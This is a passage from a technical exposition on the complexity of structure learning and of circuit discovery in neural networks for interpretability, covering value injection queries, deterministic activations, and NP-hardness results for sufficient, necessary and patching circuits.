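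*Mixing-Free and Signal-Optimal Learning of Gaussian Graphical Models from Glauber Dynamics* (Tirukkonda and Dasarathy, 2026) reduces the number of updates needed so that it grows as 1/α², where α is the strength of the weakest edge. This matches the known lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. Halving α then requires about four times as many updates, instead of 32 times as many. The algorithm needs fewer observations but not necessarily less computing time, since it compares candidate sets of neighbours much as the exhaustive method does.

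### Interventions and the direction of arrows

A learner who can set variables can also find edge directions that observation alone can't determine. Suppose X and Y share an edge in a Bayesian network. We set X at random, which cuts any arrows into X, and see whether the distribution of Y changes with X. If it does, the arrow points from X to Y. If it doesn't, and no effects cancel exactly, the arrow points from Y to X.

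In the lung cancer example without pollution, four graphs fit the data equally well. Suppose we persuade a random half of smokers to quit and their rate of cancer falls. Then the arrow between smoking and cancer must point to cancer. The other two arrows must point away from cancer, because otherwise cancer would be a collider and we would have seen that in the data. This experiment settles all three directions, whereas altering the X-ray images would show only that the images don't cause cancer, leaving three possible graphs.

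The hardest case is a clique of s variables whose edges are all undirected in the essential graph. If we can set only one variable at a time, we may need s − 1 experiments, because in the worst case each experiment shows only that the variable we set comes before all those we haven't set yet, leaving the order of the rest unknown.

Setting many variables at once takes far fewer experiments than setting them one at a time. We number the variables in binary and run one experiment for each digit, independently randomising all the variables that have a 1 in that place. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment sets one of them and leaves the other free, which reveals the direction of their edge. For a clique of 100 variables, seven experiments are enough. Fewer than log₂ s experiments may not be enough for a clique of s variables, because each experiment may leave the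 order within half of the remaining variables undecided. These counts assume that each experiment includes enough samples to detect the effects.

Interventions can also help find the edges themselves. Finding them with independence tests alone is very slow when the graph contains a large undirected clique. If we have full control over the variables, we can hold all of them fixed except X and Y, change X, and see whether Y responds. For 100 variables, there are only 9,900 ordered pairs to check.

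But whether changing one variable affects another can depend on the values at which we hold the rest. If Y is 1 only when both X and Z are 1, changing X has no effect on Y while Z is 0. In a large system, finding values that reveal an effect can be the main difficulty, especially if we can't observe every variable.

### Overriding wires and seeing only the output

Angluin, Aspnes, Chen and Wu studied this difficulty in *Learning a circuit by injecting values* (2006). Their circuits are networks of logic gates, whereas a circuit in interpretability is part of a neural network. Each wire gets its value from a gate, whose inputs are other wires. In a value injection query, the learner fixes the values of any wires, leaves the rest free and sees only the value of one output wire. The learner must use these queries to produce a circuit that would give the same output as the original in every such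 experiment.

The difficulty depends on the depth, which is the length of the longest path to the output, and on the fan-in, which is the largest number of inputs to any gate. Angluin and colleagues prove the following results for n wires:

| Gates | Fan-in | Depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Constant | Proportional to log n | Polynomial time |
| AND, OR, NOT | Unlimited | Constant | Polynomial time |
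| AND, OR | Unlimited | Unlimited | Exponentially many experiments |
| AND, OR | 2 | Unlimited | NP-hard |
| AND, OR, one threshold gate | Unlimited | Constant | NP-hard |

The threshold gate in the last row outputs 1 if at least two of its inputs are 1, so adding even one fairly simple gate can make the problem hard.

The first result shows the value of intervening inside the circuit. *Learning Acyclic Probabilistic Circuits Using Test Paths*, a later paper on random gates by Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, points out that earlier research suggests no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the same class of circuits by setting only the inputs.

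Their method uses test paths. To study a wire, the learner picks a path from it to the output and fixes the other inputs of the gates along the way. The other input of an AND gate must be 1, because a 0 would force the gate to output 0 and block the signal. In a circuit of depth 10 with two inputs per gate, a path has at most 10 of these side wires, which gives at most 1,024 possible settings. At depth 100, there could be about 10³⁰ settings. The learner doesn't know in advance which wires are on the path, but when the depth is logarithmic, a polynomial number of experiments can cover every setting of every group of wires that might matter.

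Counterexamples make deep circuits easier to learn. Suppose the learner can propose a circuit and receive an experiment whose result the circuit predicts wrongly, if there is one. It can then learn circuits of any depth in polynomial time if the fan-in is constant or the gates are all AND, OR and NOT. It can also learn these circuits without counterexamples if it only has to be right about most experiments drawn from some distribution. So part of the difficulty comes from having to predict the results of rare experiments correctly.

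### Richer values, shortcuts and random gates

Wires that can take many values make learning harder. *Learning large-alphabet and analog circuits with value injection queries* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2008) shows this with a reduction from the clique problem. To look for a 10-node clique in a 1,000-node graph, the reduction would use 10 wires that can each hold the name of any node. A chain of 45 gates checks every pair of these wires, and each gate passes a signal along only if its two nodes share an edge, so the signal reaches the output only if the 10 nodes form a clique. The circuit has just 56 wires and three inputs per gate, but to predict its behaviour correctly, the learner has to find a clique or establish that there is none.

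Limiting the shape of the circuit avoids this problem. A connection is a shortcut if a longer path also joins the same two wires. Shortcuts are awkward because a wire that we need to fix further along a test path may also be an input to the wire we are studying. If there are no shortcuts, Angluin and colleagues can learn circuits of any depth with at most about

$$n^{2k+1}s^{2k+2}$$

queries, where k is the fan-in and s is the number of values a wire can take. Even for 100 wires with two values and two inputs per gate, this is about 640 billion queries. A second algorithm allows a limited number of shortcuts around each wire, but the exponent grows with that number. In language models, most components pass their output directly to all later layers as well as to the next one, so shortcuts are everywhere.

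The same paper extends the method to continuous values by rounding them. Small errors can grow at each gate, so deeper circuits need finer rounding. If each gate can at most double an error, keeping the output within 0.01 in a circuit of depth 10 requires about 6 billion rounding levels. The guarantee for continuous circuits therefore also requires logarithmic depth.

If we can observe only the output, sometimes no set of experiments can identify the graph. Suppose a circuit outputs u AND w, where w is a copy of u. A second circuit has the same output gate, but its w is always 1 unless we override it. Both circuits output u if we leave w alone, and both output u AND the fixed value if we fix w. Only the first has a connection from u to w, and we would have to observe w to detect it.

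Random gates cause a different problem because they can spread a wire's effect over several paths. Suppose a wire has two copies and the output gate picks one of them at random. Changing the original wire always changes the output, but fixing one copy to isolate a single path halves the effect. With ten such stages in a row, a test path carries 1/1,024 of the full effect, and detecting it takes on the order of a million repetitions. For two-valued circuits with constant fan-in and logarithmic depth, Angluin and colleagues prove that this loss is small enough for learning to take polynomial time.

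If wires can take four values, testing one path at a time may reveal nothing. In one example from Angluin and colleagues, a gate turns a bit into two random bits whose parity equals the original bit. Separate wires carry the two bits to a gate that outputs their parity. If we leave all the wires free, the output always equals the original bit. If we fix either of the two wires, the output is a fair coin flip whatever the original bit was. This is the same problem that parities cause for tests on samples, but here it arises inside the system. To avoid it, they let the learner transform the value on a wire instead of only replacing it with a constant.

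Many of these difficulties come from seeing only the output. Angluin and colleagues cite work on gene networks showing that learning the structure is tractable when every node's state is visible and each node has few inputs.

### Which barriers remain

Better access can therefore remove the noisy parity barrier, determine arrow directions that samples cannot, and avoid exponentially many independence tests. But it does not make the smallest Bayesian network easy to find. LEARN would remain NP-hard even with an oracle that ran experiments on the observed variables and reported the probabilities for a few of them at a time, for the same reason as with the earlier oracles. We can predict the result of an experiment by deleting the arrows into the variables we set and computing probabilities in the remaining network, which is at least as simple as the original.

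In the hard instances, an experiment would show that C and F do not affect each other, but LEARN would still require us to choose a direction for the arrow between them. The algorithms for logic circuits avoid this kind of choice because they may return a circuit of any size that behaves correctly.

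## What reading the weights removes and what it leaves

The hardness results suggest an argument that automated interpretability faces the same barriers as structure learning:

1. Explaining a neural network means finding a small dependency graph over its components.
2. Finding small dependency graphs is hard.
3. White-box access, the ability to read a network's architecture, weights and activations, does not remove that hardness.
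4. Trained networks are not an easy special case.

If all four premises hold, no efficient algorithm can reliably explain trained networks. The first premise depends on what we count as a component, and the fourth on what training tends to produce. The second and third are claims about computation, which we can test against the results so far.

The second premise is true of many versions of structure learning, but for different reasons. The smallest Bayesian network is hard to find because its arrows must not form a cycle, and a noisy parity because a partly correct answer looks no better than a wrong one. White-box access might remove one of these difficulties and leave another, so we have to check the third premise separately for each, though the argument needs only one difficulty to remain.

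### What white-box access removes

The difficulty with cycles disappears first. Chickering and colleagues note that the best Bayesian network is easy to find if we know an order of the variables that fits it and the distribution is faithful to some graph, which may include hidden variables. The distributions in their own hardness proof meet the second condition, so knowing an order would make even those instances easy. It would tell us whether C or F comes first in each group, which was the only hard choice. For data about patients or genes, knowing such an order means already knowing much of the answer, but a feedforward neural network's architecture provides one.

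*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* uses this order in a method called CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activation from earlier activations by linear regression, with a penalty that pushes most of the coefficients to zero. It fixes all links from later to earlier components at zero, so no cycle can form and the problem splits into a separate regression for each location in the network. CircuitLasso never estimates the order from data, so it can't benefit, as NOTEARS did, from variances that reveal the order.

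However, the order covers only the network's own components. Merging components into one variable can create cycles even when the original network has none, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. For example, suppose a neuron in layer 2 and a neuron in layer 5 represent the same concept, and we treat them as one variable. If a neuron in layer 3 takes input from the layer 2 neuron and feeds the layer 5 neuron, the new graph contains a cycle.

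Hidden variables are also less of a problem. The LEARN construction needs a hidden common cause in every group, but nothing in a neural network is hidden unless the researcher leaves it out. This happens in practice with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of features. They reproduce the activations only approximately, and the part they miss can carry information that the graph of features doesn't show.

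Noise disappears as well, because the same input always produces the same activations. In the earlier example with 100 bits, a learner who could choose the inputs needed 1,515 queries to find the relevant bits of a noisy parity. If a network computes the parity without noise, 101 runs are enough, one on a starting input and one for each bit we flip.

Finally, activation patching lets a researcher intervene on any component and then read all the others. The learners of logic circuits in the previous section saw only one output wire, so they could miss a connection between two internal wires. Geiger and colleagues contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, and note that we can measure and manipulate a network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy".

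### Deterministic activations

The lack of noise also causes a problem. Suppose a small network reads the month, X, and computes the quarter, Y. It then uses only Y to compute Z, which is 0 in the first half of the year and 1 in the second. The true graph is X → Y → Z. We run the network on random months and use the known order to test each possible edge while fixing the other earlier variables.

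- **Month and quarter:** There is nothing to fix. The two are dependent, so we correctly keep the edge.
- **Month and half:** We fix the quarter. The half is then constant, so the test finds independence and we correctly reject the edge.
- **Quarter and half:** We fix the month. The quarter is then constant, so the test finds independence and we wrongly reject the edge.

The resulting graph has no parents for Z, even though the quarter completely determines Z. The PC algorithm makes the same mistake. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows that in a chain like this, where the first variable determines the second, PC deletes both edges to the third. More data would not help, because both independences are real.

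The same thing happens throughout a neural network. If we fix everything a component reads, its activation can't vary, so no test can detect its influence on anything later. Such tests can detect only edges from the network's inputs. Faithfulness therefore fails systematically rather than by coincidence, and the second condition for Chickering and colleagues' easy case does not hold.

D-separation, with a capital D, adapts d-separation to deterministic variables. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) gives a fast algorithm for it. To apply the rule, we start with the set of variables whose values we know and repeatedly add any deterministic variable whose parents are all in the set. A path is then blocked at any non-collider in this larger set. The rule correctly predicts the independences in the month example. But if we know a neural network's whole input, the set grows to include every component,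 and we learn only that all the components are independent.

A better algorithm could not recover the missing edge from these independences either, because the data would be identical if the network computed the half directly from the month, which would make the true graph Y ← X → Z. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) shows that an exact search for the best-scoring graph can find the true graph's equivalence class despite deterministic variables if that class has fewer edges than any other that fits the data. Here the two candidates have two edges each, so this condition fails. Exact search is also slow, so Li and colleagues apply it only to the deterministic variables and their neighbours. That would save little time in a neural network, where every component after the input is deterministic.

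*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) shows how to recover some graphs with deterministic variables, but it requires the effect of each arrow to contain an independent source of randomness that the cause lacks. In our example all the randomness comes from the month, so neither arrow meets this requirement.

CircuitLasso uses regression instead of independence tests, and on this example regression gives the right answer. If we predict the half from the month and the quarter, the best linear fit gives the month a weight of zero. With other functions, regression can give the wrong answer. Suppose a network squares a positive number and then takes the square root of the result. The final value equals the original number, so the regression would link those two directly, although the last step reads only the square.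 *Scalable Circuit Learning* therefore treats the regression as a rough guide to the strongest dependences and warns against interpreting its weights as exact causal effects.

Patching solves the problem more directly. We run the network on February and set the quarter to 4, and the half changes from 0 to 1. Then we hold the quarter at 1 and change the month to November, and the half stays at 0. These experiments show that Z depends directly on the quarter and not on the month. They work because they create combinations, such as February in the fourth quarter, that never occur in an ordinary run. But a network may respond to such combinations in ways that play no part in its normal behaviour.

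### Whether a component ever matters

A patching experiment shows whether a component matters on a given input. Finding out whether it matters on any input at all can be much harder.

Consider a logical formula φ made of AND, OR and NOT, with variables that can each be 0 or 1. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true, and deciding whether such a choice exists is NP-complete. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show how to turn any such formula into a neural network quickly. They use ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and a constant, and output the total, or 0 if the total is negative. When the inputs are 0 or 1,

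$$\text{NOT }x=\text{relu}(1-x),\qquad x\text{ AND }y=\text{relu}(x+y-1),$$

and we can build OR from these two, because "x or y" means the same as "not both false".

We now build the network for φ, add one more input z, and finish with a neuron that computes "φ AND z":

$$\text{output}=\text{relu}(\varphi+z-1).$$

The output equals z when φ is 1 and is 0 otherwise, so z can affect the output if and only if φ is satisfiable. An efficient algorithm for deciding whether z can affect the output would therefore also solve satisfiability, and no such algorithm exists if P ≠ NP.

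This holds even though we can read every weight. For the formula "a AND NOT a", the neuron for φ computes relu(a + (1 − a) − 1), which is always 0, so we can see at once that z never matters. If the formula has hundreds of variables and thousands of clauses, we can still read it from the weights, but working out whether any assignment satisfies it may take exponential time. Patching doesn't remove the difficulty either, because, as with the oracles for LEARN, we can quickly compute the result of any patch from the description we already have.

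If we patch the neuron for φ to output 1, changing z changes the output. This confirms only that z is an input to the last neuron, which we knew from its weight, and doesn't show whether the neuron for φ ever outputs 1 in an ordinary run. Geiger and colleagues define one variable as a parent of another if changing the first changes the second for some setting of all the other variables, including settings the network never reaches by itself. By this definition, z is a parent of the output even when φ is unsatisfiable. So direct links are easy to find, but it can be very hard to tell whether they ever affect the output in an ordinary run.

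Barceló and colleagues studied several related questions about models with inputs of 0 or 1. They compared neural networks with decision trees and with perceptrons, which are networks with no hidden layers:

| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Networks with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
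| Do the values of these particular inputs guarantee the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do the values of some k inputs guarantee the output? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Sigma-2-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the remaining inputs give an output of 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class coNP is like NP, except that a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no, rather than yes. #P contains the problem of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any.

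The network for "φ AND z" illustrates two of these results. If the output is 0 on some input where z is 1, then z = 1 guarantees that output only if φ is unsatisfiable, so checking the guarantee means ruling out every possible solution to φ. With z fixed at 1, the number of inputs that give an output of 1 is the number of solutions to φ. For the first question in the table, Barceló and colleagues use vertex cover. They write a formula that is true when the chosen nodes touch every edge of a graph, and start from the input where no nodes are chosen. The smallest number of input variables we must change to make the output 1 is the size of the smallest vertex cover.

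All these hardness results hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so avoiding very deep networks would not be enough to escape them.

### Possible inputs and sampled inputs

Checking whether z matters on a given sample of inputs is much easier. We run the network on each input twice, once with z set to 0 and once with z set to 1. If z matters on at least 1% of the inputs we might draw, testing about 460 random inputs gives a 99% chance of finding one where it matters. This is enough for many purposes, because researchers often want to explain what a model does on ordinary text.

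However, sampling can miss rare effects. If φ checks a 20-bit password, z matters for only about one in a million settings of those bits, and a million random inputs would miss its effect 39% of the time. With a 100-bit password, sampling would almost certainly miss it. Reading the weights might reveal the password if the network stores it openly, but the satisfiability argument shows that no efficient method can find every such condition.

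In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) compared how much of the input a small classifier of handwritten digits needs on sampled images and on all possible inputs. The classifier divides each image into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to determine all of its predictions on 510 test images, but 15 were needed across all 4.3 billion possible inputs. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two inputs that differ in that block, match on the other 14 of the 15, and get different predictions.

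Simas could check 4.3 billion combinations because the classifier was a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree covers a range of values for each block and gives one prediction. To test whether we can ignore a block, we look for two leaves with different predictions whose ranges overlap on every block we keep. If we find them, two inputs can match on all the kept blocks and still get different predictions, so we can't ignore the block. This takes one comparison per pair of leaves, however many inputs each leaf covers. For an arbitrary logic circuit, Simas proves that checking whether we can ignore even one input is coNP-complete.

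Restricting the inputs can also make the explanation ambiguous. If every combination is possible, there is always a single smallest set of inputs that determines the output, and it consists of the inputs that can each change the output on their own. But if two inputs are always equal in our sample, either one may be enough to predict the output, and the sample gives us no reason to prefer one. The month and the quarter were ambiguous for the same reason.

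For every two sampled inputs with different outputs, an explanation must include at least one variable whose value differs between them. Finding the smallest such set of variables is a version of set cover, which is NP-hard. Sampling therefore makes a proposed explanation easy to check, but the smallest one can still be hard to find.

### The full graph is already known

Structure learning is hard because the graph is unknown, but a neural network's designers chose its computation graph, so one might object that interpretability has no graph left to find. Geiger and colleagues accept that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. They call these facts "known, but opaque", because a list of weights and activations doesn't help people understand what the network is doing.

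The size of the graph is a large part of the problem. A language model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, has 156 components. If each component reads the output of every earlier one, except that heads in the same layer don't read each other, there are 11,298 links. Nearly all of them may matter slightly for some input. This graph is correct, but it is no more informative than the Bayesian network with every possible arrow. Explaining one behaviour requires a much smaller graph that still reproduces that behaviour.

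Knowing the order of computation doesn't tell us which links to keep. Similarly, choosing the best parents for even one variable in a Bayesian network seems to be hard when the order is known. The third premise is wrong about cycles, hidden variables and noise, but white-box access does not by itself remove the need to choose a small set of links from exponentially many possible sets.

Testing each link separately may not be enough to make that choice. Suppose two attention heads both copy the right name to the output, and either is sufficient. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both breaks the behaviour. We can't always work out the effect of removing a set of links from the effects of removing each link alone, and 11,298 links have about 10³⁴⁰¹ subsets.

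## The complexity of finding circuits in a fully visible network

A huge number of possible circuits does not by itself make the search hard. A hundred variables can form 10¹⁹⁶ different trees, yet the Chow–Liu algorithm finds the best one from 4,950 pairwise measurements. But for many definitions of a circuit in a neural network, Adolfi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm works on every network unless P = NP. They prove this for neural networks directly, without going through graphical models, and the result holds even when the algorithm can read every weight.

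### Definitions and results

The networks are multi-layer perceptrons made of ReLU neurons, with a final step that turns each output into 0 or 1. A circuit is a set of neurons with all the connections between them, and its size is the number of neurons in it. We run a circuit on its own by setting the activations of all other neurons to zero.

Researchers look for different kinds of circuits. Suppose that neurons a and b each copy the input to an output neuron, which outputs 1 if it receives at least one 1. We run the network on input 1 and list only a and b, since every circuit needs the input and output neurons. Each of the two is a sufficient circuit because it produces the right output on its own. A necessary circuit must include at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit, so here it must contain both. To change the output, we have to ablate both neurons or clamp both (fix their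 activations at a chosen value) to 0. On input 0, ablation changes nothing, but clamping either neuron to 1 changes the output.

Patching replaces activations from a run on one input with activations from a run on a second input, to try to produce the second input's output. To make our network output 0 on input 1, we must patch both neurons with their values from input 0. The network's output is robust to losing either neuron alone, but not to losing both.

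Each question has a local version, which covers one known input or a finite list of inputs, and a global version, which covers every possible input. For example, a global ablation must change the output on every input.

| Query | What to find or decide | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most k neurons that produce the network's output on their own | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
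| Counting | The number of sufficient circuits with at most k neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Necessary circuit | At most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ablation | At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping | At most k neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
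| Patching | At most k neurons that, with activations from a second input, give that input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Concept neurons | At least k neurons that are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another | Polynomial time | Open |

The problems listed only as NP-hard are in Sigma-2, but their exact difficulty is open.

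### A clique inside a network

The hardness proof for sufficient circuits starts from the problem of finding a clique of k nodes in a graph. Adolfi and colleagues turn the graph into a network with four layers:

1. One input neuron passes the input on.
2. One neuron for each node of the graph copies the input neuron.
3. One neuron for each edge outputs 1 only if the neurons for both of its endpoints output 1.
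4. One output neuron outputs 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons do. This is the number of edges in a clique of k nodes.

For example, a graph with five nodes and the six edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 1–5, with k = 3, gives a network of 13 neurons. On input 1, all six edge neurons are active. The output neuron activates when at least three of them are active, so the network outputs 1.

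We now ask whether a circuit of at most eight neurons gives the same output. It needs the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three edge neurons, which leaves room for at most three node neurons. An edge neuron is useless unless the circuit also contains the neurons for both of its endpoints. Three edges have just three endpoints in total only if they form a triangle, so the circuit must consist of nodes 1, 2 and 3, the edges between them, and the input and output neurons. The edges 3–4, 4–5 and 1–5 have four endpoints, so a circuit that used them would need nine neurons.

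The same reasoning works for any k, with a limit of

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}+k+2$$

neurons. (If the graph has fewer than k(k − 1)/2 edges, it can't contain the clique, and we can answer no without building the network.) An efficient algorithm for finding small sufficient circuits would therefore solve the clique problem efficiently. Each clique of k nodes also corresponds to exactly one circuit of this size, so counting the circuits is as hard as counting the cliques. A count would have been useful, because it would show how likely a heuristic is to stumble on a sufficient circuit.

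For a graph with 1,000 nodes and half of all possible edges, the network has about 251,000 neurons. We know what every neuron does, including that each outputs 1 on input 1, and we can predict the result of any patching experiment. But to find a sufficient circuit of 57 neurons, we still have to find a clique of 10 nodes in the graph.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) had already used this construction in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* to challenge a common hope in the cognitive sciences. Many researchers expect artificial networks to be easier to study than brains because they can observe and alter every part of a network. They suggest that any theories inside a network could be "just as hard to discover as those out here". The proofs do not go that far, since they concern only the search for small circuits, and full access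 does remove some difficulties, such as noisy parities and hidden variables.

### Choosing a subset instead of an order

The hard instances of LEARN are hard because we have to find the right order of the variables. In the clique network, we already know the order of the neurons and the direction of every connection, but choosing a subset is hard because the value of a node neuron depends on which others we include. For example, node 1 is more useful with nodes 2 and 3 than with nodes 3 and 4.

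Koivisto's result about choosing the parents of a single variable is a closer parallel, because there too the order is known and the difficulty is choosing a subset. However, the scoring penalty keeps the parent set small, and nothing similar limits the size of a circuit.

The difficulty hardly depends on the network's input. Adolfi and colleagues point out that we can give the input a weight of 0 and the input neuron a bias of 1, so that the neuron always outputs 1 and the network ignores its input. Finding a small sufficient circuit is still as hard as finding a clique, so more data about how the network responds to different inputs could not help.

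### Shallow networks and approximate answers

Finding sufficient circuits is hard even in simple networks. The clique network has four layers, one input, one output and no weight larger than 1. The sizes of its biases and of the circuit we want depend only on k. Clique is W[1]-hard, so under the usual conjecture, finding sufficient circuits is not fixed-parameter tractable even if we take all these quantities as parameters together. Clamping remains hard in networks with a single hidden layer.

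Limiting the total number of neurons does help, because we can then try every subset. Limiting both depth and width also helps, because it limits the total. But trying every subset is practical only for very small networks.

The 2024 paper also rules out algorithms that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest possible. Suppose an algorithm never used more than five extra neurons. We could run it on a network with six connected copies of the difficult part. Five extra neurons can't be spread over all six copies, so at least one copy would contain an optimal solution, from which we could read off the clique.

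Adolfi and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the minimum in percentage terms. The proof relies on requiring neurons in the circuit to connect back to the input, even if they would output the same value without that connection. Under standard conjectures, they also rule out efficient algorithms that are right with high probability or in all but a small number of cases.

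These proofs don't rule out a guarantee of finding a circuit within, say, a factor of three of the smallest. Such a guarantee is easy to achieve in the clique network. For k = 10, we can choose any 45 edge neurons and the neurons for their endpoints, of which there are at most 90. With the input and output neurons, the circuit has at most 137 neurons, while every sufficient circuit has at least 57. The LEARN construction had a similar weakness, since a network within 1% of the smallest was easy to find.

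Patching is harder to approximate. The proof uses the dominating set problem, which asks for a small set of nodes in an undirected graph such that every other node has a neighbour in the set. In the proof's network, each node of the graph has a copying neuron, which passes on one of the inputs, and a checking neuron, which is active only if the copying neurons of the node and all its neighbours are active. The network outputs 1 only if every checking neuron is inactive.

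If all the inputs are 1, every checking neuron is on and the output is 0. If all the inputs are 0, the output is 1. We want to run the network on the all-1 input and get an output of 1 by patching in as few activations as possible from the all-0 input. Patching one copying neuron to 0 switches off the checking neurons for that node and its neighbours. To switch off every checking neuron, we have to patch the copying neurons for a dominating set.

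If, as conjectured, no fixed-parameter algorithm can solve clique, then no efficient algorithm can find a dominating set within any constant factor of the smallest. The same limit therefore applies to patching. Adolfi and colleagues use similar constructions for ablation and clamping, and a related covering problem for necessary circuits.

### One input and every input

We can check a local sufficient circuit with a single run, so the local problem is in NP. We can therefore translate it efficiently into a satisfiability problem and give it to a standard solver, which may work well for some networks.

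A global circuit can be hard even to check. The earlier network for "φ AND z" can output 1 only if the formula φ is satisfiable. If we remove the neurons that compute φ, the remaining circuit always outputs 0. It is faithful on every input exactly when φ is unsatisfiable, so to verify even this trivial circuit, we have to rule out every possible solution to φ.

The Sigma-2 proof combines this difficulty with the choice of a subset. It starts from a formula that is always true and consists of several terms joined by OR. The question is whether some k of the terms are enough to keep it always true. For example, "x OR NOT x OR (x AND y)" stays true for all values if we keep only the first two terms. (In the proof, each term combines three variables or their negations.)

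Adolfi and colleagues build a network that computes the formula, with two neurons for each term. They also need to stop a circuit from saving neurons elsewhere. Each variable has one neuron for x and one for NOT x, so exactly half of these neurons are active on any input. An additional neuron switches on only if it receives as many 1s as there are variables, and no term can affect the output without it. If we drop any variable neuron, the additional neuron fails on some input. A circuit can therefore leave out only terms. With 20 variables and a limit of 10 terms, the question becomes whether a global circuit of at most

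$$3\cdot20+2\cdot10+2=82$$

neurons exists. A brute-force check of just one candidate would need about a million inputs, and with 100 variables it would need more than 10³⁰.

Simas's work on removing inputs, rather than neurons, separates the difficulty of checking a set from the difficulty of choosing one. If every combination of input values is allowed, only checking is hard, because there is just one smallest set. If some combinations can't occur, we also have to choose between sets, and Simas proves that finding a set of inputs no larger than a given size is then Sigma-2-complete.

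The form of the problem also affects how closely we can approximate the smallest set. If a table lists every allowed input, an efficient algorithm can get within a logarithmic factor. Simas proves that if a logic circuit describes the function and every combination of inputs is allowed, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximation factor almost as large as the length of the description, unless P = NP.

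### Circuits that fail on new inputs

Researchers sometimes find a circuit that closely matches a model on a dataset but fails on other inputs, which is one kind of "interpretability illusion". Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between local and global problems partly explains this. Practical search methods run in polynomial time and test circuits on a limited set of inputs. If P ≠ NP, these methods can't reliably find small global circuits, so we should expect some of the circuits they return to fail on untested inputs.

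There is good evidence that such failures happen. In vision models, Hadad and colleagues found that even infinitesimal changes to the input made circuits from sampling-based methods unfaithful. But these failures can be explained without a difference in complexity. Even if global circuits were easy to find, a method that tests circuits only on a dataset could discard neurons that the dataset never uses, such as those that detect a rare password. The theorem shows that no efficient method can fix the problem for every network.

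### Questions with fast answers

Some queries are easy, such as finding neurons that respond to a concept, at least under a simple definition. We choose a threshold and two lists of inputs, one with the concept and one without it. A neuron qualifies if its activation reaches the threshold on every input in the first list and stays below it on every input in the second. With 1,000 images of dogs and 1,000 without dogs, we run the network 2,000 times and check each neuron.

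This is fast because we can judge each neuron without considering which others we have chosen. It is still fast if we also require that silencing the neuron changes the network's behaviour. However, the query won't find a concept that the network represents only as a combination of neurons.

Testing robustness is feasible if we are interested in only a few neurons. For one input and a set of 20 neurons, we can try removing every subset in about a million runs, whatever the size of the network. Testing all inputs this way is practical only if the network also has few input variables. With 20 binary input variables, the same test takes about 10¹² runs.

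Adolfi and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for circuits that only have to contain one neuron whose removal is known to break them.

### Objections to the hardness results

The theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues mention redundancy as one possible reason. If many circuits in a network perform the same task, a heuristic is more likely to find one of them, but it is also harder to say which one explains the behaviour.

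Finding a sufficient circuit remains NP-hard when the inputs are continuous, like the activations that enter a layer of a language model. The proofs use inputs of 0 and 1, and that restriction can make a problem harder. Linear programming, for example, is easy with continuous variables but NP-complete if every variable must be 0 or 1. For sufficient circuits, though, we can use the version of the clique network that ignores its input and always outputs 1, so it makes no difference whether the input is binary or continuous. The search also stays NP-hard if the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, or on only 90% of them, because a circuit in this network matches either everywhere or nowhere. The proof of Sigma-2-hardness might not extend to continuous inputs, since it depends on an input that sets each variable to true or false.

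Exact agreement may also be too strict. Researchers usually accept a circuit if it comes close to the model's score, often on average over a dataset. A small tolerance doesn't help when outputs are either 0 or 1, because a circuit within 0.4 of the network's output must match it exactly. It could help with continuous scores, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying approximations of the network's output in future work.

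Hadad and colleagues allow continuous inputs and a tolerance. They count a circuit as faithful if its output stays within a distance δ of the network's for every input in a region, such as all small changes to a given image. To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the network and feed both the same input. A verification program tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ for any input in the region. This worked on several standard vision models, so some claims about every input in a region can be checked in practice. The result doesn't establish how hard it is to find the smallest circuit that passes.

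The theorems also concern perceptrons, while most work on language models studies transformers. Transformers contain perceptron layers, which do all the computation if the attention heads contribute nothing. The worst-case results should therefore apply to searches for individual neurons in transformers. They apply less directly when each node is an attention head or a whole perceptron layer, because the network then has far fewer nodes. The language model with 156 components from the previous section has about 720 million sets of five components, which a computer could try one by one on a short input. But it has about 2 × 10¹⁵ sets of ten, and about 10⁴⁷ sets of any size.

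The difficulty may vary between architectures, and complexity theorists have started to study other kinds of model. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) analyses the complexity of explaining additive models, which add up separate contributions from their inputs. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when explanations can be computed efficiently for ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Simas finds that knowing a function's decomposition or symmetry can make it possible to check in polynomial time which inputs the function needs. Someone still has to supply that structure and verify it. This may be easier for a system designed with the structure in mind than for one that acquired it in training.

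## Settling for less than the smallest circuit

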